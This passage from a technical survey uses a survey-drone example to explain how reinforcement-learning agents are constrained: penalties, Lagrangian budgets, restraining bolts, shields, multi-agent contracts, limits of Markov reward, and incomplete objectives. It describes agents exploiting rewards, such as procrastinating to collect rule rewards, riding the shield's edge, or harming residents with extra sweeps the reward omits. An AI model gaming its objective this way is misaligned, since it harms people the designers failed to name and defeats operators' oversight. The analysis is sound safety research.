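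Suppose that the designer takes the zone rule out of the reward machine. A drone that crosses N can then still finish the mission and earn its reward of 1, but it loses an amount p on entering. It can finish in 60 steps through N, entering at step 30, or in 100 steps by the lawful route. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

- **Through N:** 0.99⁶⁰ − 0.99³⁰p ≈ 0.547 − 0.740p
- **Around N:** 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

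The lawful route is better if the penalty p exceeds (0.547 − 0.366) / 0.740, or about 0.245. In general, the penalty must exceed the difference in discounted return between the best violating run and the best compliant run, divided by the discount at the step when the drone incurs the penalty.

The threshold does not depend on how serious the violation is. If the designer raises the reward for finishing from 1 to 10, the threshold rises to 2.45, and a penalty of 1, which was ample before, no longer deters the violation. A lawful route of 150 steps instead of 100 raises the original threshold to 0.44. If the lawful route is blocked, the compliant alternative is worth 0 and the threshold is 0.74. With a penalty of 0.3, the agent would therefore comply perfectly in tests where the 100-step lawful route is open, but commit the violation once that route is closed.

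The threshold is much higher when the drone might enter N by accident. Say the drone can pass close to N in 100 steps, with a 2% risk that a gust blows it in, or keep well clear in 150 steps, with a 1% risk. The shorter route is worth about 0.144 more but adds one percentage point of risk. If the gust comes at step 50, the penalty must exceed 0.144 / (0.01 × 0.605), or about 24, for the drone to prefer the wider route, which is roughly a hundred times the penalty that stops it from crossing N on purpose.

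Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a penalty that is large enough for any task whose rewards lie in a known range. In their setting there is no discounting, and a run ends when the agent enters an unsafe state. The reward for entering must lie below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D is the longest expected time to the end of a run, across all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. C measures how much control the agent has. It is 1 when outcomes are deterministic and approaches 0 as they depend more on chance. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 and runs last up to 300 steps, the reward for entering an unsafe state must be below −300 when C is 1 and below −30,000 when C is 0.01. The best policies then minimise the probability of entering an unsafe state.

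The delay between a mistake and its consequence also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers a case in which an agent that becomes unsafe receives a penalty on every later step.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* argues for a penalty that grows with the delay between the action that makes a violation unavoidable and the violation itself. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the required penalty is about 0.11 per step if the delay is at most 10 steps, and about 1.7 per step if it can reach 100.

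Designers might respond by setting an enormous penalty. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that when actions have deterministic outcomes, there is always a finite penalty that makes the best policy safe and optimal among safe policies, as does any larger penalty. They warn that in practice a very large penalty can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that in a small grid with lava, large penalties slowed learning and small ones let the agent walk into the lava. In their method, the learner estimates the penalty from the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates so far, and raises it as that gap grows.

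### A limit that works as a budget

A constrained Markov decision process keeps limits separate from the reward by adding a cost function, c(s, a), and a limit, d, to the usual five parts. The best policy has the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. If the cost is 1 when the drone first enters N and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the probability that a flight enters N. A limit of 0.05 then lets the drone enter N on at most 5% of flights.

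The standard way to solve such a problem turns the limit back into a penalty, but an adjustable one. It uses a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and the combined objective

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy on the reward r − λc.
2. Estimate how much cost the policy incurs.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above d, and lower it, though never below 0, if the cost is under d.
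4. Repeat until both settle.

Each round is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that the answer to this relaxed problem comes arbitrarily close to the answer to the constrained one if the class of policies is rich enough. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty λ, and rescaling the task reward does no harm because λ adjusts to it.

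However, the best policy will use the whole 5%. Let q be the fraction of flights on which the drone crosses N deliberately. Its expected return is 0.366 + 0.181q, which increases with q, so the optimum is q = 0.05. The drone flies through the forbidden zone on one flight in twenty, even in perfect weather, because each crossing saves 40 steps. The operator who accepted a 5% risk was probably thinking of gusts. If gusts blow the drone into N on 3% of the flights on which it tries to avoid the zone, the best policy uses the rest of the allowance by crossing deliberately on about one flight in fifty.

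No fixed penalty would produce this policy reliably. The drone always crosses if the penalty is below 0.245 and never crosses if it is above, while at exactly 0.245 every mixture is equally good. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, notes more generally that for some shapes of the trade-off between objective and constraint, no fixed penalty leads to the constrained solution. It adds that a designer can find out whether a problem has such a shape only by more or less solving the constrained version. A constraint is therefore a good choice when the operator actually has a budget. For zone N, the operator wants no deliberate crossings, and the theorem of Massiani and colleagues shows that a large enough penalty is just as good in that case.

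Setting d to 0 removes the budget, but a trained policy may still break the rule. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the limit to 0 for two constrained algorithms in simulated navigation tasks and report that such methods still often violated the constraint, while their own learned penalty did better. Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed a constrained algorithm. The limit applies to the exact solution of the mathematical problem, which training only approximates. The drone can also break the rule many times while λ is still rising.

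### Priorities without an exchange rate

An operator can often rank goals without knowing how many minutes of flight are worth one violation. For the survey drone, the ranking might be staying out of zone N, then keeping the battery reserve, then taking the photographs, then speed. A lexicographic objective orders policies as a dictionary orders words, first by zone violations, then by battery violations if the policies tie, and then by photographs if they tie again, so no number of photographs can make up for entering zone N.

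One way to implement this is to learn separate estimates of the reward and the number of violations to expect from each action. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a design by Neufeld in which the agent uses these estimates to narrow its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward.

A strict ranking of goals can have odd consequences when the top goal has no deadline. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can easily be adapted to a patrol drone. The drone must return to site A infinitely often and, subject to that, maximise its average reward. It earns 1 for each step at another post, and each trip to A takes two steps without reward. If it stays k steps between trips, its average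 is k/(k + 2), so a longer stay is always better. It can reach the maximum average of 1 only by lengthening its stay after every trip. The drone then still returns to A infinitely often, but its visits become ever rarer, which no operator who asked for regular checks would accept.

Kazemi and colleagues propose a reward machine that occasionally, at random, requires a visit and penalises the agent until it makes one. They prove that if these requirements are rare enough, and the penalties for failing to meet them large enough, the best policy satisfies the specification and comes as close as the designer likes to the highest average reward. If an operator only wants A checked every hour, the plan should specify that interval.

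### Restraining bolts

The restraining bolt, named after a robot-control device in *Star Wars*, imposes rules on a learner from outside. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the learner and the authority setting the rules may observe different features of the same world. A drone might learn from its position and speed while the bolt receives the airspace authority's map. The bolt contains temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward for satisfying it. An automaton tracks each formula, much as in a reward machine, and the learner receives the automaton's state and the extra reward.

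Rewarding an agent for complying with conditional rules encourages it to prolong its runs, as does rewarding it for the share of clauses satisfied. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld give the example of a car that could exploit a rule about stopping for pedestrians by driving longer on empty streets. They report that in some scenarios no choice of rewards works, because the agent either ignores the rule or procrastinates. In normative restraining bolts, each formula therefore describes a violation instead, and the agent loses reward when that violation occurs.

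That leaves the size of each penalty. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, calculate it from a ranking. Their Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts treat each norm, meaning a rule about what the agent ought to do, as a separate objective:

1. The designer writes a violation formula for each norm and ranks the norms.
2. Software turns each formula into an automaton that resets after a violation, so that repeated violations count.
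3. An algorithm computes the values of all policies that would be best under some set of positive penalties.
4. From these it picks the policy that follows the ranking, and a linear program finds the smallest penalties that make this policy the best.
5. The agent trains on its ordinary reward minus those penalties.

Under these penalties, every optimal policy minimises violations of the top norm, then violations of the next among the policies that remain, and so on, with the ordinary task last. These violations are discounted over time, however. At γ = 0.99, two violations at step 100 add up to about 0.73, while one violation at step 10 counts as 0.90, so an optimal policy may break a rule twice late rather than once early. An operator who cares about the plain number of violations would need γ very close to 1.

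Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the next was to avoid areas with bandits. Under the second norm alone, the merchant circled near home until time ran out, since the only way to the market led through a dangerous area. Under both norms, it crossed that area once and then avoided another, even though crossing again would have brought more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. Few designers would have guessed these values from the ranking, since the more important norm has the smaller penalty. This is presumably because reaching the market also earns ordinary reward.

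The method also handles rules about what to do after breaking a rule. In another test, a merchant had to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area. When forced through one such area, the merchant handed over its goods, and it avoided the next dangerous area. Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, an operator can suspend or restore a norm without retraining the agent, which would suit a temporary flight restriction.

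Computing the penalties for the sunset example, which has two norms and a small map, took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory. A strict ranking also fails when every course of action carries some risk. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions should never leave the garage, because any journey carries more risk than none. Similarly, a survey drone whose top norm is to avoid zone N would stay on the ground if wind gave every flight even a one-in-a-million chance of drifting into the zone.

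Their alternative scores each policy on a weighted sum of task performance and compliance, in which higher-ranked norms count for more but not infinitely more. A large improvement on a minor norm can then justify a slight decline on a major one. A search tries different penalties, trains policies with them and keeps the penalties whose policies score best. This brings back an exchange rate, but the designer sets it explicitly and can inspect it.

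One test of the method used Pac-Man, with a norm against eating ghosts. Agents without the norm ate about 3.6 ghosts per game, and agents with it ate fewer than 0.01. The average score fell from about 1,500 to about 850, since ghosts are worth points. A harder version added a higher-ranked duty to eat one ghost early in the game. With the same penalties, one standard learning algorithm (PPO) failed in this duty in 4% of games and won 82% of games, while another (DQN) failed in 41% and won 18%. Correct penalties therefore do not ensure good behaviour, because the learner still has to find the policy they favour. The search for penalties also takes a lot of computation. It involved 100 trials with five policies each, or about 2,500 hours on a single processor core at the 5 hours per policy that the longest training runs took.

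### Shields

Unlike penalties and multipliers, which shape what the drone learns, a shield checks each action before the drone carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Neufeld and colleagues trace shielding in reinforcement learning to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018).

A fast drone 10 metres from the boundary of N has broken no rule but may be unable to stop, so blocking only the last step into N isn't enough. Massiani and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the set of states from which failure can be avoided forever. A shield has to keep the drone inside such a set, and finding it requires a model of how the drone and its surroundings can move.

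Consider a drone flying straight towards N on a line of cells, where a distance of 1 means the last cell outside the zone. At each step it can change its speed by one cell per step, and it can also back away. The builder of the shield starts with every combination of distance and speed outside N. A program deletes each combination from which every available action might lead into N, then each from which every action might lead to a deleted combination, and continues until a pass deletes nothing. The surviving combinations depend on the model of the wind:

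| Speed towards N, in cells per step | Smallest safe distance in calm air | Smallest safe distance if gusts can push the drone one cell per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

Now suppose the drone is 8 cells away at speed 2 and its policy selects acceleration to speed 3. Under the gust model, the drone might end up 4 cells away at speed 3, where it would need 7 cells, so the shield blocks the acceleration. The shield can let the drone stay at speed 2, because the worst outcome is then 5 cells away at that speed, where 4 cells are enough.

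If the drone starts in a surviving state, and the world does only what the model allows, no policy can make it enter N. This guarantee is much stronger than any that a penalty offers, and it holds from the start of training, when the policy is still random.

The guarantee also depends on the model. A shield built for calm air would let the same drone accelerate, because its model predicts that the drone will be 5 cells away at speed 3, where 4 are enough. With a gust at every step, the drone is only 4 cells away. The shield makes it brake, but the drone is 1 cell away after the next step and inside N after the one after that, even though the shield never malfunctions. Widening the model helps until the worst case is so bad that no state counts as safe, and the shield would have to ground the drone. Jansen and colleagues (2020) developed a probabilistic shield that avoids this by blocking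 actions whose estimated risk is too high, but its guarantee then depends on the probabilities as well.

For rules about order, the builder adds the machine state to the model, as in the previous section's product. The shield can then stop the drone from photographing B until it has photographed A. It cannot enforce "eventually photograph A" in the same way, since no single action breaks that clause.

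Aircraft and robots move continuously, so engineers often use other tools for the same purpose. Massiani and colleagues describe backup controllers, which take over near the edge of the safe set, and control barrier functions, which define a set of safe control inputs at each moment. Either can work with an existing controller, whatever its task. In the wider arrangement, called runtime assurance, a complex controller flies the vehicle, a simpler one that engineers can analyse stands by, and a switch determines when to hand over. The hard part is designing a valid safe set, which Massiani and colleagues say is often as difficult as designing an optimal controller.

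A policy trained behind a shield may not learn to avoid a forbidden zone itself. Suppose the policy proposes flying straight into N, the shield turns the drone aside, and the drone finishes the mission. If the learning algorithm credits the result to the proposed action, the policy learns to favor flying into N, and the drone enters the zone once the shield is removed. Crediting the action the drone actually took corrects this error, but the drone still never enters N during training, so the policy does not learn to avoid it.

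The policy can learn to use the shield as a brake. Flying at full speed until the shield intervenes may be the fastest way to the target, but it keeps the drone at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the wind model matters most. A penalty for each intervention discourages this, though the designer must decide how large to make it, as with any other penalty. The designer can also treat the shield as a permanent part of the drone. The shield must then be as reliable as any other critical part, and a test should count how often it intervenes as well as how often the drone enters N.

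### Contracts between learners

A shield that treats a second drone as an unpredictable part of the environment must allow for it flying anywhere, which may leave the first drone no room to move. Under a contract, each drone can assume that the other behaves reasonably and guarantee something about its own behavior in return. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train agents separately under such contracts and still draw conclusions about the whole team's behavior.

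The main example is a grid of nine road junctions, each with a controller for its traffic lights. Each controller must keep its queues short, assuming that the neighbouring junctions keep theirs short. Traffic may not flow even if every controller fulfils its contract, because the assumptions are circular. If all nine junctions are jammed, every assumption is false, so every contract still holds, just as the drone could fly into N in smoke without breaking its contract.

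Induction solves the problem for rules about what must never happen. All the junctions start with short queues, and each controller guarantees short queues at the next step if its neighbours have short queues now, so queues stay short at every step. Kazemi and colleagues extend the idea to goals that a finite automaton can track. Each controller observes how far its neighbours have progressed through their own specifications, but not their exact states.

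Each controller then trains against an imaginary opponent that plays the neighbours. At each step:

1. The opponent chooses what the controller will observe of its neighbours, within what their specifications allow.
2. The controller chooses its action.
3. The opponent chooses the neighbours' exact state, consistent with that observation, so as to do the most harm.

The value of this game, v, is a probability of success that the controller can achieve even in the worst case. For two controllers, the paper proves that

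probability that both succeed ≥ v₁ × v₂

If the values are 0.9 and 0.8, the pair succeeds at least 72% of the time. According to the paper, the proof extends to larger networks. For nine junctions, values of 0.99 would give a bound of 0.91, but values of 0.9 would give only 0.39. The bound is therefore of little use for a large team unless its members are very reliable. The true probability may be much higher than the bound, since real neighbours are not trying to do harm.

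Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems. Two agents on a grid of 12 cells learned to swap places without colliding. A ring of 16 heated rooms had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach 21 to 22 degrees at some point. Nine road junctions had to keep each queue to at most 20 cars for 100 steps, with each controller receiving only whether its neighbours' queues were short, medium or long. On a laptop, training took 10 minutes for each of the first two problems and 100 minutes for the junctions. Training was this quick partly because the rooms are identical, as are the junctions, so one policy could control all the rooms and another all the junctions. A survey drone and a ground vehicle would each need a separate policy. The theory also assumes that every agent always has information about its neighbours' progress, which a lost radio link would prevent.

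### Dividing a team's task

In that work, each agent already has its own specification. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) starts from one task for the whole team and derives the contracts from it.

The running example is a maze in which a chess knight, a king and a rook must press coloured plates to open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. An automaton describes the task, with an event such as "press yellow" on each transition. The team has to press the yellow plate twice. Only the knight can reach it the first time, by jumping over walls, but the rook has to press it the second time because the knight is then holding down the blue plate. The method gives each occurrence of an event its own label so that different agents can be responsible for different occurrences.

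Each labelled event gets a small automaton with three states. The event is "armed" if the team may need it later, "active" if it can happen now, and "resolved" if the team no longer needs it. Klukas and Neary prove that these automata, run together, reproduce the original task exactly, provided that the task's automaton is deterministic and has a single end state that the team can reach from every other state.

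A contract covers one or more of these events. It includes the automata that track them, a time limit and a required probability of success for each event, and a rule for choosing which event comes next. The assigned agent must achieve each event within the time limit, with at least the required probability, even from the worst position it might start in. Any agent that can do so may take the job. The required probabilities have to be high because each event adds a chance of failure. If ten events must all succeed, each needs a success probability of about 99.5% for the team to finish 95% of the time.

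An optimiser assigns agents and sets success requirements that would be enough for the team with as little improvement as possible. Agents that fall short train further and are tested again, and then the optimiser reruns. In the maze, the king had a 1% success rate at the first yellow plate and 55% at reaching the throne by one path, so the optimiser switched the team to another path and later moved several events from one piece to another. The trained team completed the maze in the one run that Klukas and Neary recorded.

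They also compared the method with three existing ones on three benchmarks. In two, agents on a grid press buttons in the right order, and in the third, two cooks make and deliver soup. On each benchmark, they trained their method five times with different random seeds and ran 50 final tests after each training run. It succeeded in all 250 tests per benchmark, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. The other methods were less consistent.

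In separate timing pilots with three seeds, the other methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train as the new method. On the soup task, the median training time was 132 seconds for the new method and 1,369 to 1,447 seconds for the others. Contracts may not be the reason, because the new method stored its estimates in a table, whereas the others trained neural networks. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that the pilots cannot separate the effect of contracts from the effect of using a table. The pilots also stopped after a fixed amount of experience, so they do not show how long each method needs to reach a given success rate.

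The settings are simple in ways that matter for drones. The team carries out one event at a time, which avoids most of the circularity problem because no other agents are acting. Idle agents are assumed not to get in the way, but an idle drone still drains its battery and occupies airspace. The success rates come from 128 test runs with sampled starting positions, but the contracts are defined by the worst starting position, so the tests do not prove that any agent fulfils its contract.

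The designers also supplied the automaton and a correct way of detecting each event. In this framework, the agent assigned to an event reports whether it succeeded, and the next contract begins based on that report. If a drone photographs smoke over site A and reports success, its partner sets off for B, and every later contract can hold even though nobody has looked for people at A.

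## Theory: what rewards cannot express and what incomplete objectives lead to

The methods described so far are ways to find a reward or a limit that fits a written plan, but no reward fits some requirements. Even when a fitting reward exists, there may be no fixed amount of training that guarantees an agent will learn to maximise it. A reward that fits the plan perfectly can also produce bad flights if the plan omits something the operator cares about.

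### Always going in the same direction

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there are tasks no such reward can express. They prove this for each of three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies from better to worse, or as an ordering of trajectories. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all share the highest return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower return.

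One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. A simpler case is a patrol drone that circles four waypoints, where its state is the waypoint it has reached. At each waypoint it can go clockwise or anticlockwise. The operator accepts either direction but does not want the drone to turn back. A deterministic policy picks one direction for each waypoint, so there are 16 policies, and only the two that pick the same direction at every waypoint are acceptable.

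Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. The clockwise policy passes through every waypoint, so clockwise must be a best action at each of them, since otherwise the drone could do better by changing direction somewhere. The same is true of anticlockwise. Both actions are therefore best at every waypoint, and any policy that chooses between them is optimal too. One such policy goes clockwise at waypoint 1 and anticlockwise at waypoint 2, so the drone shuttles between the two forever and earns as much reward as a drone that completes its circuits.

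Giving one direction slightly more reward does not help. If the clockwise policy has a higher return than the anticlockwise one, then switching the anticlockwise policy to clockwise at some waypoint raises its return. The switched policy turns back, yet it ranks above the acceptable anticlockwise policy.

Such cases are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a full model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, which few drone designers could supply.

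The theorem assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and a fixed discount factor. It also depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, some Markov reward can always achieve this. They require the reward to express the whole ordering of policies because training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimum, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies it does find.

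### What memory repairs

Adding the last direction the patrol drone flew to its state solves the problem. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for each step that repeats that direction and 0 for each step that reverses it. A drone that never turns back gets the maximum reward, and any other drone gets less. Reward machines add this kind of memory, which works for any rule that can be checked from a finite record of the flight.

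Even a reward with memory cannot distinguish two policies that produce the same flights. Suppose the operator prefers a drone that would land if its camera failed to one that would fly on, but the camera never fails in the simulator. Any reward then gives both policies the same return. Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which the preference is between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. To express the operator's preference through a reward, the designer has to make the simulated camera fail occasionally.

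Skalse and Abate examine three further classes of task, and memory helps with them to different degrees.

**Several objectives.** They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering based on several rewards only if that ordering amounts to a weighted sum of them. This excludes strict priorities, thresholds, and maximising the worst of several scores, except in trivial cases. Suppose avoiding zone N takes strict priority over taking photographs, and the reward gives 1 per photograph and subtracts 1,000 for entering N. A policy with 10 photographs and a 0.01% chance of entering scores 9.9, while one with 11 photographs and a 0.02% chance scores 10.8, so the reward wrongly ranks the riskier policy higher. With a larger penalty, the same error still occurs at smaller differences in risk. The result does not apply to the penalties that Neufeld and colleagues compute from a ranking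 of norms, because those penalties only have to make the best policy follow the ranking.

Adding memory to the state lets a reward handle several objectives within one flight, but not rules about averages over many flights. If the state includes counts of the photographs of A and B, a designer can set the reward at landing to the smaller count. The theorem instead concerns the smaller of the two averages over many flights. A drone that takes ten photographs of A on half its flights and ten of B on the rest averages five of each, which beats a drone that takes four of each on every flight. The reward at landing gives the first drone 0 and the second 4, and most operators would presumably also prefer the second. But memory of one flight is not enough for a rule such as "at most 5% of flights may enter N", because it doesn't include what happened on the others.

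**Risk.** A drone that finds 5 people on every flight has a lower average than one that finds 11 on half its flights and nobody on the rest, which averages 5.5. A cautious operator might still prefer the first drone, for example by valuing each flight at the square root of the number found, which averages 2.24 for the first drone and 1.66 for the second. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can transform returns in this way if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and every sequence of states and actions counts as possible. Under those conditions, the only changes that preserve the order of returns are multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant.

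Adding memory to the state fixes this case. If the state includes the number of people found so far, and returns are undiscounted, the designer can set the reward for each new person to the increase in the square root of that number, which is 1 for the first person, 0.41 for the second, and so on. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's exception that any transformation is possible in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can arise in only one way and so contains its own history.

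**Possibility.** "Always be able to return to base" is a rule about what the drone could do, whether or not it ever returns, and Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In any one environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them, but a list drawn up for calm air is wrong in a headwind. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses a genuinely modal task in all environments. Adding a record of the flight so far does not help, because the rule depends on what the wind and the battery allow next. The drone needs either a model of its surroundings, like the one a shield uses, or a special-purpose learning algorithm. Skalse and Abate cite several such algorithms and sketch another.

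### An event of unknown probability

Suppose smoke covers site A, and the drone can wait on the east or west side of the site. On one side, a gap opens with probability p at each step and the drone gets its photograph. On the other, soot permanently ruins the camera with probability p at each step. Otherwise nothing happens. Nobody knows p or which side is which. The plan is ◇photoA, with no time limit, so a drone that always waits on the side where the gap can open succeeds with probability 1, and one that always waits on the other side never succeeds.

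Until a practice flight produces either a gap or a ruined camera, the two sides look identical and the agent can only guess. If the designer accepts a probability δ of ending up with the wrong side, the number of practice steps must be at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ at 5%, that is about 2,300 steps if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. However many practice steps the designer allows, p could be small enough to require more.

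Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, base their proof on a pair of environments like these two. A "probably approximately correct" guarantee means that, with high probability, the learned policy is nearly as good as the best one after an amount of practice that depends only on the required accuracy and confidence, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that a temporal-logic formula has this guarantee in all environments if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Eventually" and "always" both fail this test. If the wrong side led into zone N instead of ruining the camera, □¬inN would be just as hard to learn.

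They also ran several published algorithms on the two-environment example. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more and more practice to have a 90% chance of reaching a near-optimal policy. An algorithm may still do well in an environment where nothing important is that rare, but its designer cannot know beforehand that the environment is like this.

A deadline solves the problem. Suppose the drone must photograph A within 300 steps, and the operator accepts any policy whose chance of success is within one percentage point of the best. If p is one in a million, a drone that picks the right side still succeeds only three times in 10,000, so either choice is good enough. The choice matters only if p exceeds about one in 30,000, and then about 69,000 practice steps, or 230 flights, give a 95% chance of picking the right side. The designer can calculate this amount of practice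 without knowing p. The survey drone's battery already acts as a deadline, but a patrol drone that recharges and carries on for months has no such limit.

Knowing a lower limit on p would also restore the guarantee. Alternatively, an algorithm could compute a guaranteed bound on how far its policy is from the best one, though Yang and colleagues point out that this bound may be too loose to be useful.

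*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a more general condition. An objective is learnable if, for any margin, there is a number of steps after which nothing that happens later can change a run's score by more than that margin. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and discounted reward machines meet it. The survey drone's machine gives a reward of 1 at most once, so at γ = 0.99, two flights that agree for the first 460 steps have returns that differ by at most 0.01. Under plain ◇photoA, two flights can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

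However, the discounted objective is learnable because it differs from the formula, and the policy that maximises it may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

For missions without an end, Kazemi and colleagues drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step, in one run without resets. Their method covers formulas that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "photograph A again and again, forever", and they prove that it converges to an optimal policy. The proof guarantees convergence in the long run but doesn't bound the number of steps, so it does not conflict with the 2021 theorem. It also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, or something close to that. An environment where soot can permanently ruin the camera, or where the drone can crash, violates this requirement. Adding an automaton with a dead end, like the "failed" state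 in the survey drone's machine, can violate it even when the environment itself is suitable, so Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that avoid dead ends.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

An agent may learn a reward perfectly and still serve its operator badly because the reward leaves something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. These contracts are agreements between people, not the assume-guarantee contracts of the earlier sections. A complete contract would set the payment for every action in every state of the world, and in practice nobody can write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay $200" does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

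Several of the usual reasons apply to rewards as well:

| Why people leave a term out of a contract | The same reason in the drone's reward |
|---|---|
| They did not foresee the case | The designer never thought of houses under the route |
| Drafting the term would take too much effort | A noise model seemed too much work for a survey drone |
| No court could verify it | No sensor measures how much a resident minds |
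| They expect to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward after the first flights |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a human employee has their own interests, but an artificial agent has only the objective its designers programmed. A conflict of interest can therefore arise simply because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly.

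People cope with incomplete contracts because they can fill the gaps. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract does not mention vases, because the worker knows that breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to let agents draw on outside norms as the worker does. They doubt that a general rule against disturbing things would be enough, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase.

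They also take a more practical lesson from economics. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that strong pay for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest, which is one argument for paying teachers a salary instead of tying their pay to test scores. By the same reasoning, a designer who cannot measure noise may do better to reward the drone's search less than its importance suggests. They argue this by analogy, without an experiment, and do not specify how much smaller the reward should be.

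### Noise over the houses

We can calculate the harm from an omission in a simple case. Suppose some houses lie near site B. Each sweep over them adds half as much to the drone's search score as the one before. Each sweep also disturbs the residents, which the operator would count as a harm of 3. The mission plan does not mention noise, so the reward is the search score alone.

| Sweeps over the houses | Search score (rewarded) | Noise cost (omitted) | Value to the operator |
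|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 15.75 | 18 | −2.25 |

The operator wants two sweeps. The reward rises with every sweep, so the best policy continues until the battery runs low. If that allows ten sweeps, the search score is almost 16 and the value to the operator is about −14. Tests early in training could easily miss this, because an agent that had learned to make one sweep, and then two, would seem to be improving in every respect.

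Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that this pattern is general under certain conditions. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, here search and quiet, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could reduce it further to increase something the objective rewards.

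Whether that is a disaster depends on two further conditions. First, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as happens when gains become less valuable, or require greater sacrifices, as they accumulate. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. If both conditions hold, the agent eventually makes the person worse off than any given level, whichever incomplete objective they chose. In the drone's case, the value of further sweeps shrinks towards zero while each still does 3 units of harm, so only the battery limits the total. If the fire service had already evacuated the houses, the noise would do no harm and could safely be left out of the objective.

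The first of two remedies they examine is to forbid the agent to change any omitted attribute. The drone would then stay away from the houses, which is safe but gives up the 6 points that two sweeps are worth. The rule is also hard to enforce, because somebody would have to know which attributes were omitted.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this keeps improving the outcome if each revision includes the attributes that matter most at that moment, the agent does not waste resources, and the agent changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. An operator who reviewed the flight after each sweep would allow the first (a gain of 8 against a loss of 3) and the second (4 against 3), then stop before a third, which would gain 2 and lose 3. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible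 outcome. However, the proofs assume that the operator notices the noise, and an operator who has forgotten the houses may not be checking for it.

### When a partial reward is safe

A hard limit of two sweeps would also have prevented the harm. Up to two sweeps, the search score and the value to the operator rise together, so an agent cannot reduce that value by improving its score.

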